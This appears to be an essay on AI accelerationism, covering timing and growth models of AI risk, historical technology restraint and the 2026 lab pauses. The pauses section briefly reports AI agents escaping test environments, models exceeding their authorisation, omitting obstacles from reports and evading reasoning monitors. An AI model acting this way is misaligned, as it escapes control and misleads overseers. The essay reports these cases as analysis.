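If a longtermist accepts that waiting has its own dangers, her disagreement with someone who cares only about the living may be less about ethics than about how much a year of delay improves safety. The second row is only about seven times lower than the fourth. The dispute looks almost entirely moral when comparing the first and fourth rows, which differ by a factor of about seven million.

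### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the subject and this time considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everybody at once, people can expect to live longer with it than without it as long as

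(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so adding up years makes the gamble look better than most people would consider it. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer.

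His next model includes waiting. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the chance afterwards, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's figures imply launching when the risk falls to about 19 per cent.

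That result depends heavily on his value for m₀, 2.5 per cent, which gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Applied to 8.2 billion people, it implies 205 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The early years matter most because that is when a delay would happen. With today's death rate of 0.73 per cent, the same formula puts the launch at the point where the risk is about 6 per cent, and most of the delays become much longer.

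| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 10% a year: Bostrom's delay | Same, with today's death rate | Risk falls 50% a year: Bostrom's delay | Same, with today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.7 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.3 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.8 years | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |

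Using today's death rate somewhat overestimates the longest delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, changing one number lengthens the delay from eight months to more than a decade.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Discounting future life by 3 per cent a year lengthens the delay to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people are moderately averse to risk as well. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

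He also considers when to wait. He argues that safety researchers can learn more once the dangerous system exists. In one scenario, the system is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk begins at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is sensible if the burst of safety research happens, but he assumes the burst and its size. The advice also requires a developer to stop when the system is most valuable and rivals are closest.

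Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push research into military programmes or less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that progress jumped when it resumed. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from haste than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

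Bostrom's 2003 argument counts everyone who might ever live, a perspective he left out of the 2026 paper, so the papers' different conclusions don't simply mean that he changed sides. Neither paper explains how to weigh the interests of people alive now against those of people who might live later.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder compares the one-off danger of launching an advanced AI with the danger that builds up while people wait. He found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who valued only their own survival should accept more. Sharing safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, because a selfish developer who would not launch at a risk of 30 per cent might launch if those techniques cut it to 15.

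### How much risk wealth can justify

Accelerationists promise abundance as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger would be worth accepting for that abundance. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing human extinction. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends the danger, and keep the wealth it has gained. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual consumption.

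In the model, each additional year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable to them and extra consumption adds less. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

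If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should stop after 40 years, when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. People would then be about 55 times richer, but there would be a 33 per cent chance that everyone had died along the way. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the stopping point comes when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth more than that, so society should never start in either case.

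The second case also limits the risk that any amount of wealth could justify. With Jones's starting values, even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, so nobody should accept a total risk above about 14 per cent to get it. This is a serious problem for accelerationist arguments that rest on growth.

Medical gains can justify more risk than economic growth can, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. If AI doubled everybody's remaining years from 40 to 80 and changed nothing else, someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk rises sharply when AI also reduces mortality. The accelerationists' best argument for taking a large risk is therefore that AI could cure ageing, not that it could speed up economic growth.

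Jones chose the 10 per cent growth rate and the 1 per cent risk as examples, and nobody has measured either. His assumption that the danger ends when people stop using AI is also doubtful, since a system that could kill everyone might not let anyone switch it off. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden summarised Jones's paper and extended the model to allow for a pause. He explained in an August 2025 correction that his code had settled on answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

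Spending on safety is another way to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draws on his later work about how much to spend on making AI safer. American regulators often value a life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per head in a year. Spread over 20 years, this would still be about 6 per cent of national output each year. Such spending need not delay AI, but it is worth that much only if it removes the whole 1 per cent, and researchers may not know how to do that however much is spent.

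### When faster growth makes people safer

There may not always be a trade-off between speed and safety, though all of these models include one. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, building on a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, ask what happens if humanity already has dangerous technology. Halting progress would then leave that danger in place indefinitely. A 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

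*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why faster growth can reduce total risk. First, people spend less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Second, richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason as in Jones's model. Risk can therefore rise as a society develops and fall once it can afford better protection, as air pollution did in many rich countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and with faster growth the decline starts sooner.

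The effect of faster growth on human survival depends on the type of danger. Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from transition risk, which comes from moving from one situation to another. Living among nuclear arsenals is a state risk, and switching on the first superintelligence is a transition risk. Doubling the rate of growth halves the time people are exposed to a state risk, but they still face the same transition. Faster growth may even make the transition more dangerous if developers have less time to test each new system.

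An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an economy has to become ten times larger before it can afford the safeguards that end the danger. Until then, existing weapons create a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. Haste adds a yearly risk of 0.4g², where g is the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate quadruples this added risk. The totals are as follows.

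| Growth rate | Years until the safeguards | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 21% |
| 2% | 115 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 46 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 23 | 10.9% |
| 20% | 12 | 17.8% |

Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to a rate of 5 per cent, above which they have to choose between wealth and safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is the best support accelerationists have in the longtermist literature, and a good argument against assuming that stopping is always safe.

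The 2024 result supports e/acc less than it first appears to, because it concerns an acceleration of every kind of technology at once, so that protection speeds up along with danger, whereas building larger AI models as fast as possible speeds up one industry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself causes enough of the danger. Their second reason depends on a richer society paying for safety, which it would do largely through the laws and public spending that Andreessen and Verdon tend to oppose. The first reason, less time in danger, does not need such policies.

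### Differential development and d/acc

If some technologies create danger and others remove it, the order in which they arrive can matter more than their overall speed. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, which he called differential technological development.

Suppose a new biological weapon becomes available in 2035 and a reliable defence in 2045, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total risk is about 10 per cent. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the gap and the risk unchanged. Bringing only the defence forward reduces the risk to about 5 per cent, while bringing only the weapon forward raises it to about 14 per cent. A person can therefore support faster vaccines and oppose faster weapons without being against progress.

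Ord notes that if advancing all progress together turned out to be bad, but advancing some parts of it were good, then advancing the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. People might then have reason to delay some science and economic growth while they improved their institutions and moral understanding, a conclusion few advocates of progress would welcome.

Buterin's d/acc emphasizes which technologies to speed up. He favoured vaccines, secure software, air filters that remove viruses, and tools that help people judge what is true online. He preferred technologies that individuals and small groups could control, because he feared that a world government or a single company strong enough to stop every danger would itself become dangerous. Buterin shares the accelerationists' belief that technology has been overwhelmingly good, but treats superintelligence as an exception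 to the rule that people can fix their mistakes afterwards.

His 2025 update went further, proposing to make the users, suppliers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. In case liability wasn't enough, he suggested a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running, and the bodies could approve only all of the chips or none.

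Accelerationists can object that nobody knows in advance which technologies will be defensive. A model that designs vaccines may also help design viruses, and if bringing the defence forward by a year also brings the weapon forward by a year, the time between them stays the same. This is a strong objection to labelling whole fields of research as safe or dangerous, but it is much weaker for air filters and wastewater monitoring, which are of little use to an attacker.

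The distrust of officials that Verdon and bayeslord express in the *Notes* also applies here, because whoever chooses which projects to fund may choose badly or favour friends. Buterin would spread the funding among many people instead of one ministry. The emergency brake on chips is harder to defend in this way, since it gives a few international bodies the kind of power that decentralisation was meant to avoid. However, limiting them to a single choice for everyone would make it harder for them to favour anybody.

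Land's followers would add that competition rewards whatever grows fastest, whether or not it protects anyone. Markets do undersupply many defences, but governments and charities can pay for them, as they have for vaccination.

People who fear superintelligence worry instead that d/acc may be too weak. Filters and secure software would help against a terrorist who used AI, and would make a takeover harder for a system only somewhat cleverer than people. They might do very little against a system that could find weaknesses faster than anyone could fix them.

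### What the models cannot supply

The most important unknown is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction. On the simple calculation above, a person who cared only about the living could support the delay if it reduced the risk by one percentage point, but should oppose it if the reduction were only half a point. No experiment can yet distinguish these cases, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk. The benefit also depends on how people use the time, since a year of intensive testing would teach them more than a year in which developers stockpiled chips and waited for permission to resume.

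The models also take the benefits of AI as given. A system that could design a cure for ageing might arrive many years before people had tested the cure and supplied it to billions of patients. Deaths during those years could be attributed to a delay in AI only if the delay also held up the treatment. The models do not establish how dangerous the world would be in the meantime, or whether anyone has the power to delay AI, which is partly a historical question.

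The results also depend on a moral judgment about the value of whatever comes after humanity. All of these calculations treat human extinction as a total loss, but a successionist who expected conscious machines to flourish afterwards would count it as a smaller loss.

These inputs also depend on each other. An AI that could cure ageing within a few years would have to outthink the world's medical researchers, and a system that capable would be more dangerous if it had the wrong goals. Someone who expects only modest progress can reasonably expect both low benefits and low risk. Accelerationists who expect very high benefits and near-zero risk need a further argument that such a system would use its abilities to help people, and no growth model provides one.

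## Historical cases of technology slowed, steered or stopped

Every calculation about delaying AI assumes that somebody can delay it. Technological determinists doubt this because they think technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. Accelerationists rely on some version of this view when they call resistance futile. The many past attempts to hold back technologies provide a way to test it.

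### The claim that nobody can change course

Three former researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, founded the American start-up Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work. The company's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than a captain steering a ship, and describes the course of civilisation as "predetermined by hard physical constraints" and by economic incentives.

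The idea is plausible because inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could build a practical jet engine before metallurgists had alloys that could withstand the heat, but once those alloys existed, many engineers could try. If one inventor refuses to take the next step, another will probably take it. Firms and states that reject a useful invention then lose ground to those that adopt it.

Unconditional accelerationists, who took the slogan "antipraxis" from Vincent Garton, are just as fatalistic but have no commercial motive. The blogger Edmund Berger's essay *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017) answers the complaint that the position "lacks praxis". Berger accepts the complaint if "praxis" means conventional left-wing political organising, but not if it means any action in the world. He asks people to acknowledge the limits of their actions and to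 accept that everything they build will eventually dissolve. Xenogothic also distinguishes antipraxis from Land's advice to do nothing, and takes from Deleuze the aim of making oneself worthy of the process.

Both positions face the difficulty that if nobody can change the outcome, urging people on is as pointless as holding them back. The ancient version of this problem, called the idle argument, is that a patient who is fated to recover will recover whether or not she calls a doctor, so she needn't call one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that she may also be fated to call the doctor, and to recover because she does.

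Mechanize could say the same about automation, which may be inevitable partly because companies like Mechanize work on it. But if their work brings automation forward, opponents can delay automation by obstructing that work. Mechanize is then left with the weaker claim that no delay lasts forever. That claim is compatible with a delay of fifty years, which would matter a great deal to anyone alive today. It also leaves open who will own the machines. *human agency at stake*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

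Mechanize's business is consistent with its philosophy, because a company can profit from history without changing it. Berger is more consistent, since he offers no programme.

### Simultaneous inventions and rival adopters

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Such coincidences would be very unlikely if each invention depended on one rare genius.

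Simultaneous inventions are less surprising if many people are looking for the same things. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by one person, 264 by two or more, and 368 by nobody. So 42 per cent of the chosen apples have more than one claimant, but more than a third of all the apples remain unpicked. Later pickers may find the rest, so simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will make a discovery eventually, but weak evidence about when. It is also evidence only about invention, and a society can decline to use what it has invented.

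Cases of rivalry between states give more direct evidence about the use of technology. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany started building its first ship of the same type the next year. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century and faced no serious foreign challenge for two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan imported Western weapons as fast as it could.

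Restraint is especially fragile when every rival decides alone. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back in any year. The chance that all five hold back is 59 per cent for one year and about half a per cent for ten years in a row. An agreement with penalties can make restraint much more likely to last, because each company then has a reason to hold back as long as the others do.

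### Four attempts at restraint

| Technology | Dates | Means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–76, with looser rules from 1979 | Voluntary moratorium, then conditions on public research money | Short delay, safer methods, then rapid growth |
| Human reproductive cloning | From 1997 | National bans, a European treaty, loss of funding and reputation | No confirmed birth so far |
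| Nuclear power | Mainly from the late 1970s | Licensing, protest, referendums and phase-out laws, alongside rising costs | Slower growth worldwide, abandonment in a few countries |
| Biological weapons | From 1972 | A treaty without inspections | A huge secret programme in the Soviet Union |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or genes that cause cancer. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for everyone it funded. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that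 could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

The rules came under strain once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. The team said it destroyed the results and started again. Regulators began relaxing the rules in 1979, as the feared accidents failed to happen, and by 1983 American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

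Human cloning has met more lasting resistance. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within a year, President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against it. Many countries passed bans, though the US Senate never passed the bans that the House approved in 2001 and 2003. In 2002 a company with ties to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof. Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason there are still no cloned people.

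A determinist can fairly answer that hardly anyone wants to clone a human. Infertile couples have other treatments, and early attempts to clone animals mostly ended in miscarriage or deformity. A country that bans human cloning also gives up no military or export advantage.

Nuclear power is a stronger example of a technology being slowed, because governments wanted cheap energy and already knew how to build reactors. American regulators nevertheless authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9 per cent. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand caused much of the slowdown, and utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Politics also mattered. France and Germany are neighbours of similar wealth, but France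 gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023.

This contrast is strong evidence against the view that physics and economics settle how people use a technology. It doesn't show that Germany chose well. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. The world hasn't abandoned reactors either, since China is building many.

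The ban on biological weapons held in the United States but collapsed in its main rival, the Soviet Union, and this kind of failure matters more for AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its programme in 1969.

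### Delay, redirection and abandonment

Mechanize's thesis is compatible with any number of delays, so the Asilomar moratorium does little to refute it. Cases of redirection fit the thesis less well. Weakened bacteria let biologists do much the same research with less danger, and the economics of insulin did not guarantee that biologists would use them. Redirection also occurs in ordinary commerce. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the use of electric motors in household refrigerators, which could have burned gas instead, to the electricity industry's influence over consumers. The kind of refrigerator people got depended on who had power in the market, although they would have had refrigerators either way.

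Permanent abandonment would refute the thesis outright, but nobody can observe it. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Almost thirty years without a cloned baby are therefore consistent with either such a ban or a permanent one, but they do count against the claim that a technology always arrives soon after it becomes possible.

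The choice of cases also biases the answer. Someone who looks only at technologies in use today will find that they all overcame resistance, because the ones that failed to are missing from the sample. Someone who wants to restrain AI will tend to remember cloning and forget the Soviet anthrax. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* asks which warnings lead to concerted action and which people ignore. A fair answer would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the results. Without one, a few famous cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

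Among these cases, restraint worked best where the technology offered little advantage or had a substitute. Germany could burn coal, and couples who wanted children did not need cloning. A machine that could do almost any job would have no substitute, so the pressure to build it would be much greater. The history therefore supports determinists more on AI than on technology in general.

### The pauses of 2026

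Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began 2026 with a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed the pledge in February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A determinist would have predicted this, since a promise to stop is hard to keep when others carry on.

Anthropic and its rival OpenAI nevertheless held back some of their work later in the year. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic called off the release of Mythos in April because the model was good at finding software flaws, and released a derivative under tighter restrictions in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August,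 cites that attack and early signs that its next model might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks.

OpenAI stopped a longer list of activities in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production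 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

The pause was short, but it changed how OpenAI works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to training its strongest models without live internet access. Like the use of weakened bacteria, this redirects the work, and it may last longer than the pause did.

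GPT-6.1 Astra is a less encouraging case. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation or describe its work properly to users. Fifty days later the company released a successor, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new model for the hardest projects. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the version already on sale on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index.

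The new model was not clearly better behaved than the one it replaced. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI abandoned one model but delayed its product line by only weeks, and it is unclear how much the delay improved safety.

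On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

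Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that some delay occurred, because the company disclosed one in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept selling new models throughout the autumn, so investors and customers had little to complain about yet. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint meant giving up a product.

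### From weeks to years

The 2026 pauses refute the crudest form of determinism. Two companies in a fierce race stopped profitable work, and neither collapsed or lost its place among the leaders. But a company can pause without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept working, four to eight delays of six weeks would use up the American lead over them.

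The value of company delays depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects this to take many years of slower work, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. A series of company delays might be enough if Amodei is right, but could at most buy time for a treaty if Lifland is.

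*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question separates two objections that Amodei makes together, that China would continue developing AI and that the benefits of AI are too great to postpone. A pause that included China would address only the first.

Asilomar shows how a short voluntary pause can lead to more durable rules. Berg's moratorium lasted seven months, and a public body then enforced rules by threatening to withhold money that nearly every American laboratory needed. No body has similar leverage over the AI companies. Amodei wants legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises proposals in which OpenAI's leaders call for shared limits on how far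 AI may exceed human ability. They say that the company paused, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

OpenAI would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check the ones OpenAI has published. The proposals also do not specify who would enforce the limits. A rival could therefore cheat much as the Soviet Union did, though the cheating might be harder to hide. Training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would have more to look for than they had with anthrax.

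## Accelerationist forecasts and how they turned out

Accelerationists say that nobody can change the direction in which technology develops, so it is fair to ask how well they have predicted that direction. The table lists their main forecasts since 1988. A forecast counts as precise enough to fail if supporters and critics of accelerationism could agree that it had not come true by its deadline.

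| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Precise enough to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a $10 million supercomputer will match the brain's computing power | 1988 | 2010 | Came true early, on his own estimate of the brain | Yes |
| Moravec: a $1,000 personal computer will match it | 1988 | 2030 | Came true early, on the same estimate | Yes |
| Moravec: robots with human intelligence will be common | 1988 | 2038 | Open | Yes |
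| Land: the thresholds in "Meltdown" converge on a runaway | 1994 | 2012 | No runaway | The date was, the event was not |
| Land: neural networks are better than rule-based AI | 1994 | None | Right | Barely, since it was a preference |
| Land: societies and companies are becoming flat networks | 1994 | None | Wrong about AI companies | No |
| Land: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" | 1994 | The "near-future" | More than 8 billion people are alive | No |
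| Land: a big upheaval is coming | 1995 | 1996 | The changes he named took much longer | The date was, the event was not |
| Land: the future will take place in China | 1990s | None | Partly right | No |
| Warwick group: the millennium bug will disrupt the digital order | Late 1990s | 1 January 2000 | Minor faults | Yes, though it was partly a hope |
| Moravec: general-purpose robots will be about as clever as lizards | 1999 | 2010 | Missed | Yes |
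| Land: "exit" is the only hope, because politics is closed | 2013 | None | Wrong | Loosely |
| Williams: capital's engine of innovation has run dry | 2013 | Immediate | Wrong | Partly |
| Srnicek and Williams: machines could do 47 to 80 per cent of jobs | 2015 | About 2035 | Open | Loosely |
| Andreessen: there will be 50 billion people or more | 2023 | None | Open | No |

Only Moravec regularly gave both a date and a measurable outcome, and he did not belong to Land's circle. Verdon, bayeslord and Andreessen set no deadlines in their manifestos, so nobody can yet score effective accelerationism's predictions.

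### Land's near future

In 1995 Land told *The Guardian* that "a really big upheaval" was coming in 1996, when computers, broadcasting and telecommunications would converge. The magazine *Compact* recalled the remark when it interviewed him thirty years later. The three industries did converge, but at least a decade later than he predicted. The iPhone and Netflix's streaming service both arrived in 2007.

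The Warwick group then turned to the millennium bug, a fault in computers that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. A *New Yorker* profile, reposted by Kritik Bakış as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), describes Land as anticipating an apocalypse. Almost nothing broke when 2000 arrived. American organisations had spent about $100 billion on repairs, but countries that did much less also had few failures, so the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

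Compact links Land's neoreactionary turn to the failure of the revolution he had expected. His group had hoped that people online would dissolve into anonymous swarms, but Facebook asked them for their real names. Land blamed the progressive establishment, which neoreactionaries call the Cathedral. In a 2013 post, he said the Cathedral would turn out to be whatever was needed to prevent a technological singularity. On that definition, no missed deadline can count against his theory, because each one only shows that the Cathedral is still strong.

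Land's expectations of China were more accurate. He told students in the 1990s that the future would happen there, and later saw the country on its way to a "modernity 2.0". China's share of the world economy has since risen from about 4 per cent in 2000 to about 17 per cent, and its companies dominate solar panels and batteries. But its government directed much of this growth, which fits badly with the claim that capital must escape political restraint, and American companies still make the leading AI models. When Land visited San Francisco in early 2026, he was thrilled by what he found and spoke of the final "breakout" of nonhuman intelligence.

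Land's best forecast was in "Meltdown", where he favoured neural networks, which learn from examples, over programs whose rules people write by hand. His preference looked doubtful in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with massive search and hand-tuned rules, but neural networks have since taken over nearly the whole field. He was not alone in favouring them, since researchers had popularised the main method of training such networks in 1986.

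He also drew a social conclusion, which has proved less accurate. In a 1994 television documentary, he said that societies, companies and computers were moving from central command towards flat webs. Training a leading model in enormous data centres now costs so much that only a few companies can afford it. The industry has become more concentrated, even though the neural networks it builds have no central list of rules.

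Land's prediction that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" cannot be proven wrong, because he never said how near he meant. In San Francisco he sounded less apocalyptic, telling his audience that "muddling through is the world that we are now living in". He also made a new prediction, again with no deadline, to the musician Grimes, who had said she wanted to make AI stop and see beauty more. He told her that "A.I. will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful."

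In 2013 Land thought that people like him could only leave, for a place such as Shanghai or a privately run city. The 2024 American election brought several of the factions he had identified among neoreactionaries close to power. He told Compact in 2025 that this was not the near future he had been seeing, and that he couldn't claim "some kind of prophetic vindication".

### Moravec's machines and the left's

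Moravec based his hardware forecasts on the retina. He compared its work with that of computer vision programs, then scaled the result up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion calculations a second. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a machine slightly faster than that from 1,100 Apple computers, for about $5 million. By 2017, a $700 graphics card for video games could match Moravec's figure. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain tenfold and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. A $2,000 graphics card did so in 2025.

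Nobody knows whether either estimate is right, but the machines did not become intelligent when they passed it. Developers also had to find training methods and pay for far more computing power than a finished model needs to answer a question. Robots have developed later than Moravec expected and in a different order. He predicted that they would progress from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and then a human being, with abstract reasoning arriving last. Language models now prove theorems, while robots still struggle to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec had himself pointed out in *Mind Children* that it is easier to give computers adult reasoning than the skills of a one-year-old, and this observation has proved more accurate than his timetable.

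Williams's judgement that capital had stopped innovating was wrong and badly timed. In the autumn before his essay appeared, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, which started the present boom. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, the kind of consumer gadgetry that Williams thought led nowhere. But the researchers worked at a public university, so the case also counts against crediting capital alone.

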